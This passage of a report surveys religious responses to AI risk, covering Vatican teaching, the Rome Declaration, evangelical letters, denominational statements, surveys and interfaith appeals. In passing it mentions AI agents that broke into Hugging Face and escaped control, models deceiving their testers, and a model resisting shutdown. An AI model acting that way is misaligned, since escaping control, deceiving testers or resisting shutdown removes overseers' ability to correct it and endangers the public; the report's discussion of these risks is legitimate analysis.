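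*Antiqua et Nova* repeats Francis's demand that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. Francis would have objected even to an autonomous drone that killed fewer civilians by accident than a human pilot did, because he thought that only a human being can make the moral judgement that a decision to kill requires. This reasoning differs from the method in AI safety that multiplies the size of a harm by its probability, and it helps explain why church leaders can take firm positions on AI without estimating the chance of catastrophe.

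The note does address extinction directly. Paragraph 9 mentions some researchers' hope that AGI will lead to superintelligence and others' fear that it could eclipse the human person, but treats both possibilities as hypothetical. Paragraph 101 describes autonomous weapons as only a small step from machines capable of large-scale destruction. It reports that some AI researchers see an "existential risk" to whole regions or even to humanity, and concludes that the danger "demands serious attention".

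The next paragraph, however, calls the misuse of AI by people with malicious intentions "the more immediate and pressing concern". The Vatican in 2025 therefore took extinction seriously but did not treat it as the main concern. Researchers in the University College London survey similarly named malicious use more often than anything else.

### The Rome Declaration

From July 14 to 16, 2026, Nobel laureates met AI researchers, diplomats and religious leaders to discuss AI and nuclear war. According to Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026), a laureates' group and IPPNW, an international federation of doctors who campaign against nuclear weapons, initiated the meeting. The Vatican hosted the first two days at Castel Gandolfo, the pope's summer residence. Pugwash, one of the organising partners, describes the meeting's purpose in *Global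 Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) as addressing the "new existential risks" that AI and nuclear weapons create, and building public support for reducing them.

The result was the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), better known as the Rome Declaration, which participants signed at Rome's city hall on July 16. Taboada and Torres Fonseca (2026), in *Nobel Prize winners sign the Rome Declaration*, count more than 30 laureates at the closing event. The total number of signatures is less clear, because CADE's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI* (2026) reports more than 200 participants, while Angelus News reports that more than 200 people signed. The signatories included Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, and the Congolese surgeon Denis Mukwege, according to The Elders' *Humanity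 at the Threshold* (2026).

The declaration is not a church document, and it doesn't bind Catholics as an encyclical does. Still, the organisers explicitly framed the meeting as an outgrowth of *Magnifica Humanitas*, as Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) reports. Religious leaders also joined the discussions on drafting it, according to ANU's *Professor Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel Laureates Assembly* (2026). Andrea Ciucci, chancellor of the Pontifical Academy for Life, linked it to what he called the encyclical's "way of Nehemiah". In the Bible, Nehemiah rebuilds the walls of Jerusalem by having many groups each repair a section. Ciucci's point was that people can only deal with AI together. (Protestant leaders have used another biblical building project, the Tower of Babel, to talk about AI.)

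The signatories describe several ways AI could make nuclear war more likely, including by speeding up decisions. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a satellite warning of American missiles and correctly judged it a false alarm. An automated system might have passed the warning on as real, and a faster warning system might have left him no time to think. The signatories want a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems, and they say an automated system should never make the final decision to launch.

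The signatories also warn about disinformation. They argue that without shared facts there can be no trust, and that without trust countries can't negotiate, verify agreements or restrain themselves. People usually class disinformation as a social harm, in contrast to extinction, but in this argument it helps cause a catastrophe. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a general form of this idea in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), which distinguishes a sudden takeover by a superintelligence from an accumulation of smaller disruptions that weaken a society until it can't survive a shock. Anyone who accepts the second possibility can't neatly separate concern about social disruption from fear of an existential catastrophe.

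The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly asks governments, companies and international organisations to enable a "coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development", with shared verification and internal and external evaluations. This covers development as well as release, which settles the ambiguity about pace. The call for a slowdown came two months before Amodei's essay and resembles his plan. The signatories also count "ungoverned AI" among existential threats, alongside nuclear weapons.

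The narrower demand about recursive self-improvement is that no organisation should start a fully automated form of it, and no government should allow it, without the means to monitor the systems and halt them if necessary. This would not rule out AI doing most of the research under human direction, or full automation in a laboratory that could show it had a working off switch. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that nobody could rely on such a switch against a superintelligence. The two conditions in the 2025 statement on superintelligence are harder to meet than this requirement.

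The declaration also partly answers Leo's question about who chooses an AI's values. It calls for developers to publish the principles that guide their models and to be liable if the models don't follow them, and for AI to respect international law and human rights. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish such principles. Publication lets outsiders criticise a company's choices but doesn't let them take part in making those choices.

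The declaration's signatories call for the "verifiable and irreversible elimination" of nuclear weapons, but they want to promote AI for medicine, science and the environment. For them, disarming AI means ending the AI race and restraining the technology's most dangerous uses. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, presents the declaration as a call to slow both races.

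### Is the pope worried about extinction or disruption?

If engineers proved that AI could never escape human control, only Leo's concern about poorly understood systems would lose much of its force. He could still object that a few people choose AI's values, that transhumanists expect salvation from it, and that it threatens work, truth and peace. He could also still defend a slower pace, because workers and schools would need time to adapt.

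If AI instead caused no unemployment, deception or war but carried a 5% chance of human extinction, Leo could still appeal to paragraphs 98 and 106, but most of the rest of his argument would no longer apply. By this test, his argument is mainly about social disruption. The choice of anniversary and the Vatican's own description support this reading. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Magnifica Humanitas* presents human dignity as the criterion that should guide technical progress.

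Others can reasonably read the encyclical as support for the safety-focused position, because slowing the most advanced training would give alignment researchers the same extra time whether governments did it to protect workers or out of fear of extinction. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed the call to prohibit superintelligence seven months before the encyclical appeared, so at least one person close to the Vatican wanted more than a slower pace. But he signed as an individual, so his signature doesn't make a prohibition church teaching.

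The encyclical is open to criticism from both sides. Those who consider it too alarmed can point out that people often use technology safely before they understand it. Doctors recommended aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. Delay also harms people, such as patients who die waiting for a treatment that AI might have found. And if only conscientious companies slowed down, they would leave AI development to the others, which is close to Trump's objection about China.

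The aspirin comparison works better for today's chatbots than for systems that pursue goals. Doctors could learn about aspirin's side effects from patients and adjust the dose, but researchers have already seen AI models deceive the people testing them. The objection about rivals is stronger, and the Rome signatories try to answer it by making the slowdown coordinated and verified.

Those who expect superintelligence to kill everyone have the opposite complaint, that Leo leaves out the most important reason to act. His argument would work almost as well without the danger of extinction. By Soares's reasoning, Leo could also lead Catholics to support worker protections and limits on autonomous weapons, which would do nothing to stop superintelligence. But if Catholics respond like the Americans in the message tests, Leo may win more support for a slowdown by speaking of work and dignity than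 by predicting extinction.

Leo defended a slowdown in May, before AI executives called for one in September. Brian Patrick Green, the ethicist in the Vatican's working group, nonetheless deferred to the people closest to the technology. His deference makes sense for paragraph 98, where engineers know more than bishops, but less sense for paragraph 107, where Leo worries that the few people who build AI have the power to choose its values. AI companies have also begun meeting with clergy about how their systems should behave.

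## Evangelical and other Protestant leaders

Protestant views on AI come from open letters, church associations, denominational votes and individual pastors, because no single leader speaks for all Protestants. In May 2025 two evangelical ministers warned President Trump against building machines that nobody can control, a view close to the safety-focused position. National church bodies have mostly written about human dignity, deception and damaged relationships. Some preachers connect AI with the end times, and several Christian writers worry more that people will worship machines than that machines will rebel.

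### The letter to Trump

The Reverends Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez released their open letter on May 21, 2025. Rodriguez heads the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference and spoke at Trump's first inauguration. Moore heads the Congress of Christian Leaders and served on Trump's evangelical executive board during his first campaign. The full text is on the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025). According to Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, the institute also shared the letter with journalists.

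Moore and Rodriguez ask Trump to convene an advisory council, or direct an existing agency, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. They want the council to include people of faith, ethicists and others whose main motive isn't commercial. In an interview for The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council*, Moore added that it should be non-partisan and independent of lobbyists.

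The two ministers support rapid work on AI tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but they oppose "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Their objection applies only to machines with all three properties. A program may be better than a chemist at suggesting new drugs, but the chemist decides what to do with the suggestions. A self-driving car acts on its own, but it isn't smarter than its passengers in general, and they can stop it.

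Other systems are harder to classify. The AI best at finding cures might plan and run its own experiments, which would make it autonomous. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 acted on their own and escaped control, but they were not smarter than people at everything. If researchers learned to control a superintelligence, the ministers' sentence would no longer exclude it. The call to prohibit superintelligence, which Moore signed five months later, would also allow a controllable superintelligence, but only with public support.

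Moore and Rodriguez are close to the safety-focused position because they fear a loss of control and think people can avoid it by choosing what to build. They cite warnings from AI researchers and Sam Altman's remark that AI might plausibly end the world. But they also mention Bill Gates's prediction of mass unemployment, and they write that nearly all religious traditions warn against a world where nobody needs to work. They don't estimate how likely any of this is.

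Moore and Rodriguez differ from most people in AI safety over how fast AI should advance. Amodei wants slower progress, whereas the two ministers want the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly" and insist that the United States win the race. Acting responsibly and winning are compatible if the race is for better tools. But Perrigo describes Trump as having embraced a race with China to reach AGI, and the winner might be the first to build the kind of machine the ministers oppose. An advisory council could point out this conflict but could not stop a company from building such a machine.

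Moore told The Christian Post he was "both an AI accelerationist and also an AI alarmist". The risks he listed included "uncontrollable machines", weaponised AI and disruption of knowledge work. He also complained that "bad, paranoid policy" had halted nuclear power in the United States for 30 years. People who expect AI to cause extinction would reject the comparison between nuclear power and AI, because a country can recover from a reactor accident.

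Early signatories included Doug Clay, who leads the Assemblies of God, a Pentecostal denomination. Later signatories included a retired English vicar and a man who describes himself only as "Christian and father". Clay's signature is evidence of his own opinion, but it doesn't commit his church the way a vote might.

### Church associations and denominations

The National Association of Evangelicals, an umbrella body for American churches, issued a policy statement on AI in October 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal column by Tim Higgins that Mint republished. In its earlier policy work, the association starts from the passage in Genesis where God makes human beings in his own image, and concludes that the development, deployment and regulation of AI must respect every person's dignity. It wants state and federal laws to protect the most vulnerable.

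The National Association of Evangelicals' list of letters and statements includes one from June 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws and one from February 2026 in support of survivors of AI exploitation. Neither is about human survival. The association's president, Walter Kim, also joined leaders of other faiths in endorsing a joint statement with five principles: accuracy, transparency, privacy, security and human dignity.

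Kim himself went further when he signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. He is more hopeful in a July 2026 op-ed, excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (2026), writing that AI offers "transformational opportunities" but that "we must shape AI before it shapes us".

The Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC) of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, released a statement of principles on AI in 2019 that more than 70 leaders signed. Its twelve articles cover subjects such as privacy, sexuality, war and public policy. The signatories accept military uses of AI that follow just war principles and think they may save lives, but deny that even highly advanced AI should ever receive the governing authority God gave to human beings.

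That last article relates to the fear of losing control to AI, but its signatories have in mind people giving AI authority, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares fear that AI will take it. A government could follow the article completely and still lose control of a system it had given no authority.

In June 2023, delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention approved a resolution on AI. *God, Humanity and AI* (Jones, 2025) quotes its call for civic, industry and government leaders to use "the utmost care and discernment" and to uphold humanity's unique place in creation. The passage describes a danger to human dignity, not survival. A former head of the convention's ethics commission explains in The Christian Post (2023) that such resolutions do not bind any Southern Baptist person or organisation, but are a serious indicator of the denomination's consensus.

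Later Southern Baptist guidance is mostly about ministry and daily life. In CBN News' *AI Starting to Replace Christian Community and Spirit-Led Sermon Prep?*, RaShan Frost, the commission's director of research, warns that treating chatbots as persons can lead to false community, hatred or suicide. Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), which Southern Baptist leaders issued in June, tells ministers to oppose deception and misinformation and to defend human dignity. Its key points do not include extinction. Yaffee's *No machine bears the image of God* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Alabama Baptists reminded believers that AI is a tool that does not supersede faith in God.

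Several denominations took part in a summit on AI in August 2026, though Higgins credits it to the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.). The United Methodist Church's *AI & Church Summit* (2026) gives the dates as August 25 to 27. A photo in UM News' *Summit probes the danger and benefits of AI* (2026) shows leaders from the Presbyterian, Episcopal and United Methodist churches and the United Church of Christ on a panel in Nashville. The Presbyterian Foundation says the summits began in Seattle in 2024, out of a wish to discuss the ethics of ChatGPT with other traditions.

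The theme in Nashville was "Human Agency", which could mean keeping humanity in charge of superintelligent machines or keeping students from letting chatbots think for them. The Presbyterians' concerns suggest a meaning closer to the second. The PC(USA)'s 2025 list included environmental damage, intellectual property, justice and fair access, along with questions about truth, sin and what it means to be human, but not human survival. *The price of AI's techno-religious promises*, published in The Christian Century, a magazine read mainly in the same churches, also counts the environment and workers among AI's sacrifices.

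These bodies may say little about extinction partly because nearly all of their documents predate the Hugging Face breach. Another reason may be that pastors work every week with people who are lonely, bereaved or unemployed, so these problems are more familiar to them than an AI takeover.

Protestants have nonetheless had some influence on AI law. Jones reports that the evangelical association and a coalition of Christian conservatives opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, and that the Senate removed the moratorium from Trump's budget bill. The coalition's manifesto, whose signatories included Albert Mohler of the Southern Baptist Theological Seminary, was about protecting the body, childhood and the family. Churches that have never taken a position on superintelligence can therefore still influence state laws on chatbots and children.

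### Revelation and providence

Joseph Hutchinson, 74, preaches to a congregation of about 150 at Gospel Light Baptist Church in Orangeburg, South Carolina. Higgins describes a sermon in which he told them that "AI wants to be God" and interpreted the technology through the Book of Revelation, which many evangelicals read as a prophecy of the end times. Hutchinson said AI had made his congregation more anxious than anything else in his roughly 50 years of preaching, including wars and the economy.

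He thinks AI surveillance would be powerful in the apocalypse that Revelation describes. In the book, a beast lets nobody buy or sell without its mark. A government that could identify every face and block every payment could enforce such a rule more easily than any earlier ruler. People who aren't religious could share this fear of tyranny.

Yet Hutchinson hopes AI will cure diseases, and he agrees with Trump that the United States shouldn't slow down and let China get ahead. He told Higgins that what he sees coming "doesn't scare me" because he is ready for the rapture, when many evangelicals believe Christ will take the faithful to heaven, but he worries about people who aren't ready.

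Belief in the end times can therefore make someone more likely to expect a catastrophe but less inclined to try to prevent it. Hutchinson observes that as more people predict doom, more conclude that the preacher and the Bible were right. His listeners hear an engineer's warning as both a technical forecast and a confirmation of prophecy. But if God has already decided how the present age will end, no treaty can change that, and the urgent task is to convert people before the end comes.

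Belief in providence, the view that God governs history, can instead reduce fear. According to The Christian Post's *Evangelicals unveil statement on artificial intelligence, say the Church needs to engage*, the Southern Baptist commission's 2019 statement says Christians "must not fear the future". Someone who trusts that no machine can defeat God's plans for humanity might put the chance of AI escaping control at 20% and the chance of extinction at zero.

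A Christian who believes that God will not let humanity go extinct can still fear lesser disasters. Christians know that God has allowed plagues, wars and tyrannies, so she has reason to want protection from an AI that could kill millions. Belief in providence can also imply duties. Moore and Rodriguez tell Trump that "Divine Providence" has made him the world's leader at this moment, and on that basis they urge him to guide AI wisely.

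These beliefs make polls about human survival harder to interpret, because some answers may reflect religious expectations rather than an estimate of the chance that engineers lose control of AI. Someone who expects God to end the present age soon might tell a pollster that AI threatens humanity, because she thinks the beast will use it, or that it doesn't, because she thinks the outcome is in God's hands.

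### British replies to the extinction warnings

After Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay in September 2026, the British newspaper Evangelicals Now asked Christian scientists and ministers about the threat from AI for its article *AI takeover*. They were mostly sceptical about extinction but not about serious harm. John Wyatt, who belongs to the AI Christian Partnership, thinks extinction "seems overblown", but he has little doubt that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially if malicious people use them.

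Gavin Merrifield, general secretary of Christians in Science, suspects that AI companies are calling for caution because their investments and share prices look shaky. He adds that people outside the companies have been asking for caution for years. Because those people had no shares to protect, his suspicion is a weaker reason to dismiss the warnings.

David Watts, a biophysicist, calls the belief that superintelligence is inevitable a myth based on a materialist worldview. He argues that machines could replace humanity only by using robots, which need electricity, whereas people lived without it for millennia. A superintelligence would need people to keep its power supply running, but only until it had robots to do so. After that, it could harm humanity without losing its power supply. Watts also expects rival groups of superintelligent robots to threaten one another with mutual destruction,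 which would endanger the people living among them.

David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister, and Mike Jackson, a Baptist minister, both use the story of the Tower of Babel to discuss AI. In Genesis, people build a tower towards heaven to make a name for themselves, and God stops the project by confusing their language and scattering them. Wilkinson reads the story as a warning against using technology to seek fame, fortune and security apart from God. He sees hype both in companies that promise utopia and in politicians and media who fear Armageddon. Jackson finds hope in the story because God's plans for humanity continue after the tower.

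All five men think Christians shouldn't simply reject AI, and most of them think the danger lies in human motives. The newspaper doesn't claim that they represent British evangelicals.

### A case against superintelligence on an Adventist website

Jones disagrees with the sceptics in an article first published in Liberty, a magazine about religious freedom. The Seventh-day Adventist Church, a Protestant denomination with a strong interest in biblical prophecy, republished it on one of its websites. He describes AGI as a combination of intelligence, generality (the range of tasks one system can do) and autonomy. He argues that systems that surpass humans and act autonomously would be uncontrollable "by nature". Even if progress is slow, he says, people will gradually hand control to machines that replace them, leaving humanity disempowered.

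He mostly asserts the claim about control without defending it, and Amodei, who hopes that research can make such systems safe, would dispute it. The second route to disempowerment doesn't depend on that claim, because companies and armies could replace people with perfectly obedient machines, one decision at a time, until ordinary people had little power left.

Jones also has a religious reason to care who wins. If human beings have no special status as images of God, he asks, "why prioritise humans at all?" He cites the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who is open to a successor species replacing humanity. Many secular people would answer that humans matter because they can suffer, love and make plans. But the question exposes a disagreement that better engineering can't settle, because someone who welcomes a successor wouldn't regard the end of humanity as a failure.

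His list of harms covers almost everything in the wider debate, including lost jobs, biological and cyber attacks, automated war, chatbots linked to suicides and concentrated power. He adds a threat to religious freedom, because an AI with superhuman persuasion could lead believers astray more effectively than any idol in the Bible. He suggests some combination of licensing, safety standards and liability. These proposals are milder than his warnings, because licensing an uncontrollable machine would not make it safe to control, although a regulator could refuse the licence.

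### Worship instead of rebellion

In *Religion And Rogue AI* (2026), James McGrath, a New Testament scholar who blogs as religionprof, wrote that his big concern is that people will "treat the work of their hands as divine", not that AI will become sentient and rebel. A week later, in *Agentic AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that AI agents are not Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, and pointed to "the humans holding the keys".

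The fear of idolatry comes from the Hebrew Bible. Psalm 115 mocks idols of silver and gold that have mouths but cannot speak, and warns that their makers become like them. The pastor Douglas Wilson opens *AI-dolatry* with this psalm and the mark of the beast. On his podcast, Blog & Mablog, he calls idolatry the central concern about AI and treats economic harm as real but secondary. Perrigo quotes the Vatican's 2025 note on AI, which says AI may be more seductive than the old idols because it can speak, or at least seems to.

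Other Protestants trace AI's faults to human sin. The Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical network, published an essay that calls AI the image of man, a copy of creatures who are themselves a broken image of God. On this view, AI reproduces human prejudice and deceit because people trained it on their own writing. Christian Daily International's *As AI emerges we should not be surprised* (2026) also attributes AI's faults to sin. This gives believers an explanation when a model lies to its testers, but the explanation is incomplete, because a system that learned from flawless people could still acquire the wrong goals if its makers rewarded the wrong results.

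Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues* (2026) reports Samuel's warning that AI has revived an ancient urge "to play God". Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only that a system pursue a goal effectively, which a chess program does without being conscious. It doesn't depend on machines becoming conscious and rebelling, which Samuel and McGrath may be right to rule out.

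Worship and loss of control could also reinforce each other, because people who treat a machine as an oracle will be slow to overrule it or switch it off, even if it is misaligned. Altman, who doesn't share McGrath's theology, wrote on X that he was very uncomfortable with people giving AI models "religious force" or surrendering their judgement to them, and called this "a real safety issue".

### Surveys of pastors and churchgoers

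Barna, a research firm that studies American Christianity, worked with the technology company Gloo to survey just over 1,500 adults in November 2025 and 442 senior Protestant pastors in December about AI that interprets "contested" passages of Scripture. The Pathway's *Most pastors wary of AI interpreting Scripture, but still use technology* (2026) reports that 94% of pastors were concerned about this, compared with 83% of practising Christians and 74% of all adults. Only 5% of the pastors rejected AI as a tool for difficult passages, and 60% wanted it to explain the main interpretations without choosing one.

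Daniel Copeland, Barna's vice president of research, fears that thousands of pastors who rely on the same AI tools will arrive at the same quick answers. That would be a loss for churches that value debate about Scripture, but it would not threaten human life.

Infinity Concepts and Grey Matter Research surveyed 1,039 evangelicals about AI more broadly. According to Outreach Magazine's *Evangelicals View AI with Cautious Optimism, New Study Reveals*, 70% were concerned about the future because of AI, and about as many thought AI was dangerous. Only 38% viewed it negatively, so at least 32% were concerned without viewing it negatively. Concern about "the future" could mean anything from fear of job losses to fear of human extinction.

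Lifeway Research asked Protestant churchgoers whether they were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity. Baptist Press reports that 28% said they weren't and 11% weren't sure, which leaves about 61% who were concerned.

None of these surveys asked about extinction, so they can't show how many pastors or churchgoers fear it. They are more useful for judging McGrath's worry. In the Barna survey, 26% of practising Christians trusted AI to decide which interpretation of Scripture is best or correct. In another Barna study, described in The Lion's *The dangers are not innate to AI itself*, 56% of respondents thought AI helps bring contentment in life and 48% would let it aid their spiritual growth. Letting a chatbot decide what a Bible verse means gives it some of the authority that Protestants reserve for Scripture and conscience. Asking it about a verse is not worship, though, and people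 have long consulted books and preachers in the same way.

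## Statements across faiths, and ties with safety groups and AI companies

Walter Kim and Johnnie Moore, evangelicals who oppose machines that people cannot control, joined Jewish leaders in Rome in October 2025 to sign a statement on AI. The signatories reject the development of superintelligence until people agree that it is safe, controllable and wanted. Most interfaith statements are less ambitious. Faith leaders who wrote to Congress in April 2026 asked for human control over weapons, and a draft interfaith report from May mentions existential risk under only one non-Christian tradition, Buddhism. Safety campaigners and AI companies have both sought out clergy. Their outreach brings more people into the debate, but it may also lend religious authority to their plans.

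### The Christian and Jewish statement

The American Security Foundation, a non-profit that works on AI policy, hosted a two-day meeting of about 40 people in Rome. Deseret News (2025) lists evangelical, Catholic, Jewish and Latter-day Saint participants, including Paolo Benanti, the friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. The foundation organised both the meeting and the statement, according to the Ethics and Public Policy Center's *EPPC President Ryan T. Anderson and Fellow Carter Snead* (2025).

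Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* names several signatories besides Kim and Moore. They include Gabriel Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition, Micah Goodman of the Shalom Hartman Institute in Jerusalem, Rabbi David Bashevkin, and Kristine Torjesen, president of BioLogos, a think tank on faith and science.

Their five principles are accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity and the common good. According to the National Association of Evangelicals, they also want independent evaluation of AI systems, protection for children, and safeguards against AI replacing spiritual authorities. Most of this applies to chatbots people already use.

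The Rome signatories propose a "collective moral red line" against developing superintelligence until "we agree it is safe, controllable, and desired by the broader public". These conditions closely resemble those in the call to prohibit superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute published the same week, which Kim and Moore also signed. But that call, as Transformer quotes it, requires "broad scientific consensus" on safety, whereas the Rome signatories write only that "we" must agree. If most of the public came to trust superintelligence while most scientists still thought it dangerous, the call's prohibition would remain, but it is unclear whether the Rome signatories would count this as agreement.

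They also write that AI can serve humanity only by "remaining a tool", just after describing superintelligence as something that moves "beyond tools". Taken literally, this would rule out any superintelligence, even a safe and popular one. The signatories probably didn't intend a permanent ban, because that would make their conditions pointless.

Their demand fits the safety-focused position, though they don't base it on a forecast of extinction. In the extracts that Christian Daily prints, they warn that authoritative AI systems subordinate human judgement and that biased ones harm vulnerable people, and they warn against worshipping AI. A believer could oppose superintelligence because it would make decisions that belong to humans, even if it never killed anyone. Torjesen signed because of the harm AI could do to vulnerable people and the good it could do for health and the environment.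 She also wants an international ban on using AI to wage war autonomously.

Deseret News reports that participants came from religions and organisations representing more than 2 billion people. That total must include the Catholic Church's members, but a papal adviser's attendance doesn't commit the Church to the meeting's conclusions.

### Grading chatbots on religion

Participants at a second summit, in Athens in 2026, reaffirmed the statement and launched Moral Compass, a project that trains religious leaders and develops tests of AI systems, according to the National Association of Evangelicals. Gerrit Gong, an apostle of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, had proposed such a test in Rome. He wanted models to portray religions accurately and respectfully (The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, 2025). Computer scientists at Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and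 Yeshiva universities were to design the test.

Tyler Deaton, who founded the American Security Foundation, told Deseret News that many models would probably get an F, partly because of how chatbots talk to children. He wants believers to use their "consumer power" to make companies improve. This could work for products that parents can choose between, but it would do little about dangerous models still in testing, like the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because customers aren't buying them yet. A model could also describe every religion perfectly and still resist being switched off.

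### The letter to Congress on AI weapons

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter that twenty people signed on April 17, 2026, addressed to the leaders of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees. The signatories want a law that keeps a "human in the loop". Before the military strikes a target that AI has recommended, a person would have to examine the choice, confirm that it complies with the rules of war, and clearly authorise the strike. Pentagon policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but they call this vague and point out that the Secretary of Defense can change it without Congress.

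Their reasons are that AI falters in unfamiliar circumstances and that it can't grasp what it means to end a human life. Better engineering might answer the first objection, but the second would hold even if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Pope Francis held the same view. The signatories would allow exceptions for missile defence and for emergencies. The missile defence exception fits their principle because shooting down a missile need not kill anyone. The emergency exception is harder to defend because it could let a machine decide to kill when commanders have the least time to correct it.

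The letter doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence, although Brian Boyd of the Future of Life Institute signed it. The human-in-the-loop law it demands addresses a different danger from the Rome leaders' red line against superintelligence. Such a law would not stop an AI from escaping a laboratory, and a ban on superintelligence would leave today's autonomous drones legal.

The 20 signers included six rabbis, a Catholic monsignor, two directors of Mormon Women for Ethical Government and two leaders of the Buddhism & AI Initiative. None signed as the head of a denomination. Rocco, in *Faith Leaders Urge Congress to Establish Guardrails on AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons*, cites a poll by the same advocacy group in which 75% of Americans already agreed with the signers' principle that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgement.

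### Concerns in other traditions

The G20 Interfaith Forum tries to bring religious views into the policy debates of the G20 countries. *AI Innovation and Human Dignity* (Richardson, 2026) lists concerns about AI by religious tradition. The paper is a draft for a meeting at Georgetown University in May 2026, and its writers planned to revise it for the forum's annual gathering that October. The table covers seven of the paper's entries.

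| Tradition | Main concerns | Main source of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Muslim | Losing the right to refuse AI; AI as an instrument of power or an object of near-worship; chatbots that give religious rulings | Yaqub Chaudhary, a scholar, and Mayssoun Olabi, a journalist |
| Jewish | Human agency and dignity; children; AI in war | Shared beliefs and the scholar David Zvi Kalman |
| Hindu | Fair access to AI, welfare and sustainable growth | The declaration from India's 2026 AI summit |
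| Buddhist | Freedom of attention; effects on how people think, especially children; for some, existential risk | Buddhist scholars and a conference held by the Dalai Lama |
| Sikh | Surveillance, discrimination and economic exclusion | Sikh scholars, including Jasjit Singh |
| Eastern Orthodox | AI that replaces human decisions or gains spiritual authority | The theologian Elizabeta Kitanovich |
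| Latter-day Saint | AI that replaces relationships, revelation or moral responsibility | The church's handbook and Gerrit Gong |

Only the Buddhist entry mentions existential risk. Richardson attributes this concern to Buddhists with a Western-informed outlook, who also emphasise climate change and see AI as amplifying greed and ignorance. They therefore trace the danger largely to human failings rather than, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, to the goals a machine might acquire. Some Eastern Buddhists are more welcoming of AI, even of robot monks.

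Essays by religious thinkers in the Future of Life Institute's *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* allow a partial check of four of these entries. Like the Muslim entry, an Islamic essay from 2024 defends people's option to "say no" to AI, individually and collectively. This option matters for human control, though the point is not about extinction. A society whose hospitals, banks and water companies could no longer run without AI might be unable to switch it off, even after discovering that it was dangerous.

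The Jewish entry and the Jewish essay both rely on Kalman, so their agreement shows only that the draft reports him fairly. He expects Judaism to contribute mainly through communal practice. Jews who put their devices away on the Sabbath, for example, have experience limiting a useful technology by shared custom, without a government ban. Custom would be harder to rely on in a race to superintelligence, because one company that ignored it could endanger everyone.

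The Buddhist essay defends freedom of attention and warns against a future of effortless satisfaction, which fits the concerns Richardson describes as common to most Buddhists. The Hindu entry is the weakest of the four because it relies on a declaration from a summit that India hosted, and a government can't speak for a religion. The declaration's seven pillars include economic growth, scientific research and access to AI. The Hindu essay also calls for AI to improve human welfare, but adds "spiritual evolution", which is not among the pillars. None of the institute's short introductions to these four essays mentions human extinction.

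Religious leaders have made a more formal commitment by signing the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Pontifical Academy for Life issued in 2020. Muslim and Jewish leaders signed it at the Vatican in January 2023, according to FAO's *AI Ethics* (2023). WCRP Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* reports that Buddhist, Hindu, Sikh, Shinto and Bahá'í representatives signed it in Hiroshima in July 2024. Richardson lists the Call's principles as transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, security and privacy. None of these is about human survival, but the Vatican wrote the text before ChatGPT existed, so the omission is weak evidence of what later signatories fear now.

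### Who can speak for a tradition

Most of these traditions have no central authority comparable to the pope. Richardson notes that Sikhs have no official statement on AI and that Judaism is decentralised. Hinduism has no governing body, Sunni Muslims recognise no single religious authority, and the Orthodox churches govern themselves separately. The Dalai Lama invited more than 120 academics, scientists and policymakers to discuss AI in October 2025, but he leads only Tibetan Buddhists. Of the seven entries, only the Latter-day Saint one quotes an institution's own rules. Under the church's handbook, AI may be used as an aid to learning and teaching but cannot replace divine inspiration.

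Seven short summaries therefore can't show how many Muslims or Hindus fear extinction. Richardson also reports that some Jewish, Hindu and Sikh leaders supported the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, though the entries for their traditions don't mention it.

The lack of central authority also complicates the tests of how AI describes religion. Richardson recommends that a model answer questions about a faith from the consensus of its adherents. When rabbis disagree on a question, someone would have to decide which answer gets the top score. If a chatbot scored well, more Muslims might rely on it for religious rulings. Olabi warns against this because a chatbot lacks deep scholarship and knowledge of people's lives.

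### The Future of Life Institute's religious outreach

William Jones, one of the draft's three lead writers, runs the Future of Life Institute's work with religious groups. The institute estimates that 84% of the world's people follow a traditional religion, and complains that a few people with "extremely unrepresentative beliefs" are making momentous decisions about the future of life.

Its staff have taken part in religious meetings on four continents. At three of these meetings, in Nigeria, Kenya and India, most participants would otherwise have little say in what American companies build. In Abuja in November 2024, the Christian Council of Nigeria and the Muslim body Jama'atu Nasril Islam agreed that religious leaders should help direct their country's use of AI, including through education and governance. Twenty-five African bishops and archbishops met in Nairobi in July 2025, and a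 Hindu organisation hosted Indian politicians and AI experts in Haridwar in September 2025.

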